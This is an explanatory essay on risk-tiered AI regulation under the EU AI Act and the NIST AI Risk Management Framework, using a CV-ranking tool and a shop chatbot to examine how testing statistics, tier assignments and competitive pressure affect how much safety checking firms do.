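# Risk-tiered AI governance and the effect of competition on safety checks

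## Risk tiers, safety checks and the question about competition

Risk-tiered AI governance is the practice of sorting AI systems into classes by how much harm they could do and applying more safety checks to the higher classes. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, takes this approach. So does the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide from 2023, but it lets each organisation decide how much checking to do. Under both, a spam filter needs less scrutiny than a medical device. The worry is that in the lower classes, where the law requires little and often nobody outside the firm looks, a firm that fears a rival will release first could save time by checking less than it should.

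A safety check here means any test, review, audit or documentation step that helps find or reduce harm, before or after release. Safety effort is the time, money and staff that a firm puts into those checks and into fixing what they find. A firm can keep every check and still cut its safety effort, for example by giving a reviewer one afternoon instead of two weeks.

### Risk and exposure

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) both define it this way. The usual method is to multiply the two, as Black and Baldwin explain in *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012), a study of how regulators handle minor risks. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing €10,000 then counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing €100, because the expected loss is €10 either way.

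That leaves open what the probability refers to. A chance of failure per use is a very different thing from a chance of failure per year, and the link between them is exposure: how many people or uses a system reaches, and so how often a given failure rate turns into harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the formula for language models:

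expected failures = number of uses × failure rate per use

A tool that ranks job applicants for employers fails when it puts a well-qualified person near the bottom for a bad reason, such as a gap in employment. A shop's customer-service chatbot fails when it tells a customer something false, for example about returning a pair of shoes. Suppose the tool ranks 20,000 applicants a year, the chatbot answers a million questions a year, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. Each year, the tool would rank about 20 applicants unfairly and the chatbot would mislead about 1,000 customers. Each of those applicants may have missed out on a job. Most of the customers will have lost a few minutes, though some will have lost money.

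### How much testing a given exposure calls for

Exposure matters so much for testing because a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

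The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests of AI models, where the exact figure for a 1% limit is 299 clean tests.

A run of 300 tests without a failure puts the failure rate below 1%. That still allows up to about one expected failure in 100 uses of a product, and up to 10,000 in a million uses.

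| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Expected failures at that limit, 100 uses | Expected failures at that limit, 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 1 |

These are upper limits. A system that passes 300 tests may be far better than 1%; the tests just cannot tell.

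The last row shows that the tester needs about three clean tests for every use the product will ever have to bring the expected number of failures down to one. If a product will have *N* uses and people can tolerate *k* failures, the number of clean tests needed is about 3*N*/*k*. *N* captures exposure and *k* captures severity, since people tolerate fewer failures when each one is worse. If the shop can tolerate 1,000 wrong answers in a million, its chatbot needs 3,000 clean tests. If employers and applicants will accept no more than ten wrongful rankings among 20,000, the ranking tool needs 6,000, twice as many tests for a fiftieth of the use. If the chatbot spreads to other shops and answers ten million questions, with the same tolerance of 1,000 errors in all, it needs 30,000.

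Somebody has to choose *k*, and AI regulators have mostly not done so. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds no major AI framework that puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour.

The 3/*n* rule has two unstated assumptions: that the tests are independent of one another and that they resemble real use. In practice, both tend to make the product look more reliable than it is. Testers often write tests as variations on a few templates, so the results are not independent. Kaur works through a case with 25 tests per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, in which each test carries about 29% of its nominal weight. In that case, 300 tests count as fewer than 90, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to above 3%. Tests can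 also differ from real use. For example, a thousand polite questions in English put no limit on how often the chatbot fails with angry customers who write in Turkish.

Brute-force testing isn't feasible for the most widely used systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. The paper offers a partial solution, which is to estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it did, and to extrapolate from the worst queries in a small sample to the worst in a large one. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for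 anyone who has to certify a product.

### Why regulators use tiers

Nobody can work out *N* and *k* separately for every AI product on the market, so regulators group AI systems and models into risk tiers. Those in the same tier carry the same safety duties because regulators judge their risk to be similar. The aim, in the words of the European Commission's text of *Recital 26*, is to fit the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks. This approach rests on the legal principle of proportionality, under which a duty must suit its aim, be necessary for it and not be excessive.

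The idea predates AI governance. In 2004 the British government asked the businessman Philip Hampton to review how regulators inspect firms (National Audit Office, *Regulatory quality*, 2008). Hampton's *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005) found that inspectors had too much to cover and often visited the wrong places. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers reached only 60% of high-risk premises but made more than 72,000 visits to low-risk ones. One pet cemetery was inspected eight times a year. Hampton recommended that no inspection take place without a reason. This approach, known as risk-based regulation, spread through environmental, food and financial supervision.

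The other argument was the burden on small firms. Hampton cites a survey in which businesses with two employees spent over six hours per employee each month on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50. A uniform duty to run thousands of tests would similarly burden a three-person software company more, per employee, than a large one.

The AI Act treats the two example products very differently. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists employment as a high-risk area, so the ranking tool faces heavy duties. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes customer-service chatbots among the everyday applications that face few rules or none beyond transparency, which means customers must be told that they are talking to a machine.

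That placement looks sensible for one shop's chatbot but less obviously right for the same chatbot in 10,000 shops, because a tier can fit each use of a product and still understate the combined risk. Black and Baldwin use farms as an example. The effluent from one farm is a very low risk, so a regulator who scores farms one at a time will rate them all low, even though thousands of farms together ruin a river. Black and Baldwin also observe that in a working agency "low risk" really means low priority, and that most regulated sites fall into that group.

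### Three questions about competition

An AI race is a contest in which firms gain by being first and safety work slows them down. A firm's delay cost is what it loses for each week or month that checks hold back a release. A higher delay cost makes it more tempting to skip a check, and a careful firm may fear that a careless rival will take its customers. Weak enforcement adds to the temptation. Hampton reports that a man was paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste and fined only £30,000, while the waste later cost £167,000 to incinerate. Anyone disposing of such waste properly would have had to compete with his price.

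The worry about AI runs together three questions that need separate answers.

To find out whether competition lowers safety effort, we have to compare what a firm does when it has rivals with what it would do without them. Competition may not lower safety effort. If customers can see a product's failures and switch to a rival, the firm has a reason to test more.

Whether competition cuts safety checks more for lower-risk products depends on whether the cut is measured in hours or as a percentage. If a race reduces checking from 1,000 hours to 900 for the higher-risk ranking tool and from 100 hours to 60 for the chatbot, the ranking tool loses more hours, but the chatbot loses 40% of its checking and the ranking tool only 10%. Neither figure measures the extra harm, which depends on what the missing hours would have caught and how many people the product reaches.

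Risk tiers might cause firms to cut the chatbot's safety checks, limit the cut, or only hide it. They would cause it if a firm moved its testers from the chatbot to the ranking tool because an authority might ask about the tool, or if it described a risky product as harmless to get it into a lower tier. They would limit the cut if a duty that binds every rival removed the advantage of skipping checks. They would hide it if firms would have cut the chatbot's checks under any rules, and the light tier only meant that nobody kept a record. A legislator would want to know which of these applies, because heavier duties for chatbots would help in some cases and achieve little in others.

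### Justified light checking and harmful cuts

Tiering is supposed to make firms check chatbots less than ranking tools, so that difference is not evidence of a problem. A light check is justified when further checking would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent, counting harm to everyone the product reaches. A harmful cut is a reduction in safety effort that removes checks that were worth their cost.

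Kaur's analysis quantifies the distinction. The amount of evidence a tester should demand depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose the tester wants to tell a system that causes harm in 1% of uses from one that causes harm in 0.5%, and initially considers the two equally likely. If a wrong release is twice as bad as a needless delay, 138 clean tests are enough, and a developer that stops there has done nothing wrong. If a wrong release is ten times as bad, the tester needs 458 clean tests, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 915.

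Kaur does not discuss races, but the same calculation shows how one could do damage. If a rival announces a launch date, delay might become ten times as costly for the maker of the ranking tool. The ratio based on the firm's own costs would then drop from a hundred to ten, and 458 tests would look sufficient instead of 915, although nothing had changed for the applicants. Much of what the firm stands to lose by waiting is business that the rival would gain, so it is hardly a loss to society.

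Some cuts made under competitive pressure do no harm, such as dropping a duplicate review. But a low risk rating is not always a fixed property of the product. Black and Baldwin separate activities that could never do serious harm from those that are low-risk only because somebody manages them well. A chatbot that recites opening hours is harmless however little the shop tests it, but one that handles refunds correctly because an employee tests every update stays low-risk only while the testing continues.

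A justified light check and a harmful cut in safety checks can look the same to an outsider, because both can result in a short test report or none. Telling them apart requires knowing what the firm would have done without rivals and what the missing checks would have found, and no single kind of evidence shows both.

Economic models come closest to isolating the role of rivalry. Researchers use them to work out what profit-seeking firms would do under stated assumptions, and so when competition would lower or raise safety effort. But the models cannot establish which conditions AI firms face. Experiments put real people into artificial races. Because researchers assign the pressure at random, they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in behaviour, but they cannot tell whether a company with billions at stake would behave like a volunteer playing for small sums.

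Audits and surveys cover the ordinary firms that build and use products like the chatbot. They can show how much checking these firms do and whether they do less when the risk is lower, but a snapshot cannot show what the same firms would do with fewer competitors. The most direct evidence on AI races comes from the record of frontier AI developers (the few companies that build the most capable models), which includes dates, test reports and delayed launches. However, this record covers only a handful of firms, and all of them are in the race, so there is no comparison group under less competitive pressure. Older industries can sometimes provide a comparison, since a new law or a new entrant may change competition in one place and not in another. But it is unclear how far a result about, say, airlines applies to software that a firm can change overnight.

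## How the EU AI Act assigns risk levels and safety checks

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems through a series of legal tests, starting with the practices it bans and ending with software it barely regulates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Most AI systems belong to the lowest two. The levels can overlap, since a high-risk system that interacts with people must also meet the transparency duties for limited risk.

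The Act splits the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The software company that makes the ranking tool is a provider, and the employers who buy it are deployers. A shop that rents its chatbot from a software company is a deployer too.

### How the provider's description sets the tier

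A system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider has in mind, judged by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider decides whether that purpose is high-risk (self-classification). National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can overrule the provider.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to reach a lower tier by understating what its product is for. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes it. For example, the Commission would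 consider an office assistant high-risk if its terms rule out hiring decisions but its website shows it picking the best five CVs from a pile.

The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 but came out on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The European Commission lists them as a draft and appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong sign of how the Commission will act and expects national authorities to follow them.

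A customer can also move a product into a higher tier. If a shop uses its customer-service chatbot to screen job applications, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The original developer must supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Developers therefore have a reason to write that exclusion into every contract, regardless of how they expect customers to use the product.

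### Banned practices and safety components

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Neither example product resembles these practices, but the ranking tool could fall under the article's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace if it were changed to read applicants' emotions from video interviews.

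The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission now counts nine banned practices, while *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, lists ten because the new material takes up two entries in the law.

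An image generator with an innocent purpose is still illegal if images covered by the new bans are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. Whether the provider may sell the product therefore depends on how much it has done to prevent harm, whereas elsewhere in the Act the risk tier determines how much the provider must do.

The next test concerns AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex I lists these laws. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must carry out the product's conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law.

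The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component because the European Parliament and Council feared that the old one covered AI with no bearing on safety. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for convenience, performance or service efficiency no longer count, so long as they do not affect safety. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines treat collision detection in a machine as a safety component, but not music recommendation in a toy.

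The change has a limited effect, however, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its maker intended. For example, a program that adjusts the heater in an infant incubator to save electricity is still a safety component, because a failure could hurt the baby.

The legislators went further with machinery, removing it from the main list of product laws so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of that collision detector will find its detailed duties there.

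### Listed uses and the exemption for minor tasks

The ranking tool is high-risk under the next test, Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates in employment.

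*Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, confirms that tools which score, rank or shortlist job candidates are high-risk. The category covers freelancers and platform workers as well as ordinary employees. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it.

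Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, provided that it does one of four minor jobs. It may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting every CV into the same layout;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advert;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, for example to flag a teacher whose marks depart from their usual standard, without replacing the human judgement;
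- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and gives performance at work as an example. That rules out the ranking tool, because it predicts who would do a job well. The program that only changes the layout of CVs can still qualify. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

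Providers decide for themselves whether this exemption applies and do not need approval. They must write down their assessment before the product goes on sale, give it to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments included dropping the registration requirement. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion of January 2026 that this would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption when they should not.

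The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information providers have to enter. Providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarise their grounds for calling it low-risk. An outsider who looks up an exempted recruitment program can see which of the four conditions its provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the condition applied.

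The missing summary would have helped authorities choose which cases to examine. Under Article 80, they must evaluate an exempted system when they have sufficient reason to think it is high-risk. If they find that it is, the provider must bring it into compliance. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements, but that intent is harder to prove than a mistake. A firm under pressure to release therefore has some room to treat a doubtful case as exempt.

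### Transparency duties and everything else

The shop's chatbot falls under Article 50, which covers systems that people could mistake for a human or whose output they could mistake for authentic content. None of the earlier tests applies, because the chatbot does nothing banned, it is not part of a regulated product, and Annex III does not mention customer service.

The chatbot's provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It must also mark the generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The article also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system is reading their emotions. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia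 para los proveedores*). Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

Article 50 does not require the chatbot's answers to be correct. The chatbot could identify itself as a machine, misstate the returns policy in one conversation out of ten, and still comply. A misled customer might have a claim under consumer law, but the AI Act does not require anyone to test for the error.

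For all other AI systems, such as spam filters and video game opponents, the Act imposes no duties specific to their tier, but it encourages firms to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Providers and deployers of these systems still have one general duty, to support AI literacy among their staff. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council decided that this was too burdensome for smaller firms, and the amended article no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

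### What the high-risk tier adds

The ranking tool's maker must meet far more requirements. Under Article 9, it must run a risk management process over the tool's whole life. It has to identify foreseeable risks to applicants, such as lower scores for people who took parental leave, then test for and reduce them. It must be able to judge any remaining risk acceptable.

Under Article 10, the CVs that the company uses to train and test the tool must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will rank, and the company must look for biases in them. If nearly all the successful candidates in its records are men, the company needs to find that out before it trains the tool on them. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where a company cannot find or correct a bias without it. The safeguards include deleting the data once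 the company has corrected the bias.

Article 11 requires documentation that lets an authority assess whether the hiring tool complies with the Act. Under Article 12, the tool must record events automatically, which helps an investigator reconstruct what happened when it ranked a particular applicant near the bottom. Article 13 requires instructions that tell employers how accurate the tool is and when it may fail.

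Article 14 covers human oversight. A recruiter using a CV-ranking tool must be able to understand its limits, disregard a ranking and stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A tool that drops an applicant 200 places because the CV was saved in an unusual file format would have a robustness problem.

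In addition to these requirements for the tool, the company must have a quality management system, monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. Small and medium-sized firms can meet some of these duties in simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended part of that relief to somewhat larger companies. Under the amended law, a provider of any size must still be rigorous enough to make its system comply.

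Employers have their own duties to follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that they are using it. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission has drafted a template for that assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A private retailer that ranks job applicants would normally not need to do the assessment.

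### Who does the checking

In most cases the provider checks its own work. Article 43 prescribes a procedure called internal control for every area in Annex III except biometrics. The ranking tool's maker examines its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it built the tool as the documents describe. Once it has signed a declaration of conformity and registered the tool, employers can start to use it without a check by anyone outside the company.

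So a high-risk label does not guarantee outside scrutiny before release. The worry that firms could cut safety checks unobserved applies to most Annex III systems as well as to chatbots. Unlike a chatbot's maker, the ranking tool's maker must keep records that an authority can later ask to see.

Notified bodies carry out outside checks. They are independent organisations that national authorities have designated to assess products. Providers of biometric systems need one unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by European standards organisations. A firm that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. For AI inside a regulated product, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often requires a notified body. Where that law lets the manufacturer rely on standards instead,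 the amended Article 43 still allows this if the standards it applies also cover all the AI requirements.

The legislators relied on self-assessment because few certifiers then had any experience with AI, and requiring their use could have created a long queue. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses later.

After an AI system is released, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and investigate. The 2026 amendments moved part of this work to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and be built into many products. For example, the AI Office would supervise a chatbot that a model developer sells directly, while a national authority would normally supervise one that a small software company builds on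 someone else's model.

| Type of system | Tier's duties apply from | Who checks before release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 2 February 2025; newest bans 2 December 2026 | Nobody, since it may not be sold | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk, in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Notified body or manufacturer, depending on the product law | €15 million or 3% |
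| High-risk, biometrics | 2 December 2027 | Notified body, or the provider if it fully applied harmonised standards | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk, other listed uses (ranking tool) | 2 December 2027 | Provider | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties only (chatbot) | 2 August 2026 | No formal assessment | €15 million or 3% |
| Everything else | No duties tied to the tier | No formal assessment | None tied to the tier |

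For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, and for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", except for banned practices. A company with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million could previously have been fined up to €15 million for selling a ranking tool that broke the rules, but can now be fined at most €3 million.

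For a very small firm, the maximum fine may be less than the cost of complying. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. The man in Hampton's review who dumped toxic waste was in a similar position. But an authority can also order a provider to withdraw its product, which is a much bigger threat than the fine to a company with only one product.

### Why the high-risk duties start late

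The duties for listed uses were originally to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amendments delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. In the meantime, the ranking tool's maker has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late being set up. Keeping the old date would also have raised compliance costs by more than the legislators thought justified. They maintained that the changes would not lower protection.

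The standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two European standards organisations missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

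In a joint opinion, the data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any postponement short because AI was changing quickly. Civil society groups opposed the whole package as a rollback of fundamental rights.

How much the delay was needed depends on how much firms need the standards, which are voluntary. A provider could have read Article 10 in 2024 and started checking its training data for bias, but it could not have known whether an authority would consider those checks sufficient. That uncertainty is expensive for a small company, which cannot easily pay lawyers to settle it. Still, the uncertainty is a better argument for postponing fines than for postponing the duty to check for bias.

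Systems already on the market before the new start dates are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council clarified that if one unit was lawfully sold before the start date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company that releases its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without a conformity assessment, while a rival that finishes testing in January 2028 needs an assessment before it can sell its own tool.

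This gives firms a reason to hurry that comes from the law rather than from customers. The effect may be brief because software companies change their products often, and a significant redesign ends the protection. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned.

### What the tiers do not measure

The Act assigns tiers without counting users or measuring harm. A tool that ranks 30 job applicants a year for one employer is in the same tier as one that ranks 20,000. A chatbot stays in its tier when the number of shops using it grows from one to 10,000. Good or bad test results don't change a system's tier either, though a provider can get a lower tier if it can claim the Article 6(3) exemption.

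The Act does not state an acceptable failure rate either, so providers choose their own. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Suppose one maker of a ranking tool accepts a wrongful ranking for one applicant in 100, and another accepts one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the first needs about 300 tests without a failure and the second about 3,000. Both could then say they had met the threshold they set, but with 20,000 applicants a year, the first maker's limit allows 200 wrongful rankings and the second's allows 20.

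An authority might reject the looser threshold as unsuitable, but it would have no official number to cite. A firm racing its competitors can therefore save time by choosing the looser threshold, because it can complete every step that Article 9 requires with a tenth of the testing that the stricter one would need.

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act do not follow the risk-based approach it claims to take. In his view, the legislators relied on little empirical evidence when they drew up the risk categories, fixed those categories in advance instead of letting a regulator assess systems case by case, and gave little weight to the benefits a system might bring. He would keep the Act, and thinks that guidelines, standards and later amendments could make its rules better match actual risks.

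In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act wrongly treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. An expert may find a risk acceptable even when the people exposed to it have good reasons not to trust the system. In related work on standards, they point out that someone still has to answer hard questions of value, such as how much unfairness to allow. If technical committees answer them, they will be making political choices without a democratic mandate.

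Ebers wants tiers that track evidence more closely, while Laux and colleagues doubt that an expert's verdict on risk can settle the matter. Levy and Perl, who found no numerical limit on risk in the major AI frameworks, want regulators to set one. A public limit would also answer part of Laux and colleagues' complaint, because applicants could see and dispute it. But choosing one would be hard, because people can agree on what counts as a plane crash much more easily than on what counts as an unfair ranking.

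There is still a good case for fixed lists, because a company can read Annex III before it writes any code and know which duties to budget for. Tiers based on measured harm could not give this notice, since nobody has the measurements before release. Tiers based on the number of users would change a firm's duties just as its product became popular, and the firm might split one product into several small ones to stay in a lower tier.

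The duties within the high-risk tier are also more flexible than the tier itself. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of their own systems, and Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. A tool that automatically rejects applicants needs stronger oversight than one that suggests the order in which a recruiter reads applications. Likewise, a provider that takes Article 9 seriously should test a widely used ranking tool more than a niche one.

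This flexibility answers much of the criticism for the ranking tool, whose testing duty can grow with the risk, but not for the chatbot, which has no testing duty under the Act. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account how widely people use such systems and how many people could be harmed. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, which do not include customer service, and only if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. If chatbots in 10,000 shops began to mislead customers on a large scale, the Commission could not move them into the high-risk tier by itself and would have to propose a change in the law to the Parliament and the Council.

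## How the NIST framework lets organisations set their own level of checking

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary method for finding and handling the risks of AI systems, for organisations of any size in any industry. Unlike the EU AI Act, it has no list of high-risk uses and no fixed tiers, so a company that uses it can decide to test its customer-service chatbot as thoroughly as it would test a hiring tool, or hardly at all.

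The framework consists of 72 outcomes that an organisation should try to achieve, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST groups them under four functions:

- Govern (19 outcomes) covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation.
- Map (18) covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure (22) covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
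- Manage (13) covers what to do about the risks, including whether to release the system at all.

Most users would start with Govern and then Map, but the order is flexible. The work should continue for as long as the system is in use. NIST stresses that the outcomes are not a checklist. An organisation with few resources may pick only some of them, so a company's statement that it uses the framework is weak evidence of how much checking it does.

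### Risk tolerance and priorities

The amount of checking depends mainly on risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. Setting a tolerance amounts to choosing *k*, the number of acceptable failures, in the earlier formula for the number of tests. NIST leaves this choice to organisations, which should follow any existing limits set by law, their industry or their profession, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST gives no test of what counts as reasonable, and it expects tolerances to differ with each organisation's priorities and resources.

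This definition fits a company that risks its own money better than one that puts other people at risk. If the ranking tool puts a well-qualified applicant near the bottom, the applicant bears most of the loss. Under the framework's Map function, the company should describe the tool's effects on individuals and communities, and under Measure, it should give people a way to report problems and appeal. But the company still decides how many wrongful rankings are acceptable.

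Once an organisation has set its risk tolerance, it should give the most attention to the risks it considers highest. NIST argues, much as Hampton did about inspections, that trying to remove every risk wastes scarce resources because some failures will happen anyway. If a system turns out to be low-risk in its context, NIST says cautiously that this "may suggest potentially lower prioritization".

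The framework gives rough guidance on priorities. Risks of serious injury or death come first, and systems that use sensitive personal data or affect people may deserve a higher initial priority than systems that interact only with other computers. The chatbot interacts with customers directly, so its initial priority would be closer to the ranking tool's than it is under EU law. The shop could still conclude that a wrong answer about returning shoes does little harm.

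The framework also recommends that organisations stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. But each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is unacceptable. The harm from a tool that ranks applicants could be hard to recognise as severe, because it is spread over many people who may never learn why they were rejected.

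### Taking the ranking tool through the four functions

Suppose the ranking tool's maker sells to American employers, adopts the framework, and then hears that a rival is about to launch. The maker could save time at every stage.

Under the framework's Govern function, the company's managers write a policy on how much risk management each product needs, name the people responsible and keep an inventory of AI systems. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Because the policy follows the company's own risk tolerance, a hurried firm could reserve thorough testing for products that might physically injure someone and give the ranking tool a light review.

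Under Map, the team records the tool's purpose, the laws that apply and how the tool could hurt applicants. For example, it might mark people down for a gap in employment, or recruiters might trust its rankings too much. The team estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, using past incidents and feedback from outsiders, and makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. How widely the team consults may depend on the tool's risk level and on company policy. A hurried team could therefore skip interviews with rejected applicants and miss a problem they would have described. The tests under Measure start from the risks the team has mapped, so a harm nobody thought of will probably go untested.

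Under Measure, the team tests the most significant risks first. To check for unfairness towards people with career gaps, it could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap and compare their ranks. It should test under conditions similar to real use, evaluate the tool for bias, and regularly involve experts who did not build it. Those experts can be colleagues from another department rather than outside auditors. The company should consult applicants and other outsiders "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". It can also leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the omission.

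Under Manage, the company decides whether to release the tool and what to do about each remaining risk. NIST lists four possible responses. If the tests show that career gaps lower an applicant's rank, the company could mitigate the risk by retraining the tool, transfer it by making employers liable in the contract, avoid it by dropping the feature that uses employment dates, or accept it by releasing the tool anyway with a note in the file. The contract clause would change who pays for a lawsuit without improving any applicant's rank. The company may consider its available resources when deciding which risks to treat first, so it can postpone dealing with a problem because it is short of staff.

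As under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the simplest way to save time is to accept a higher failure rate. Suppose the company originally tolerates one wrongful ranking in 1,000, which requires about 3,000 clean tests. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each test, the work takes 500 hours. After the rival's announcement, the company loosens its tolerance to one in 200, so it needs only 600 clean tests, or 100 hours of work. With one expert working 40 hours a week, the company can launch ten weeks earlier.

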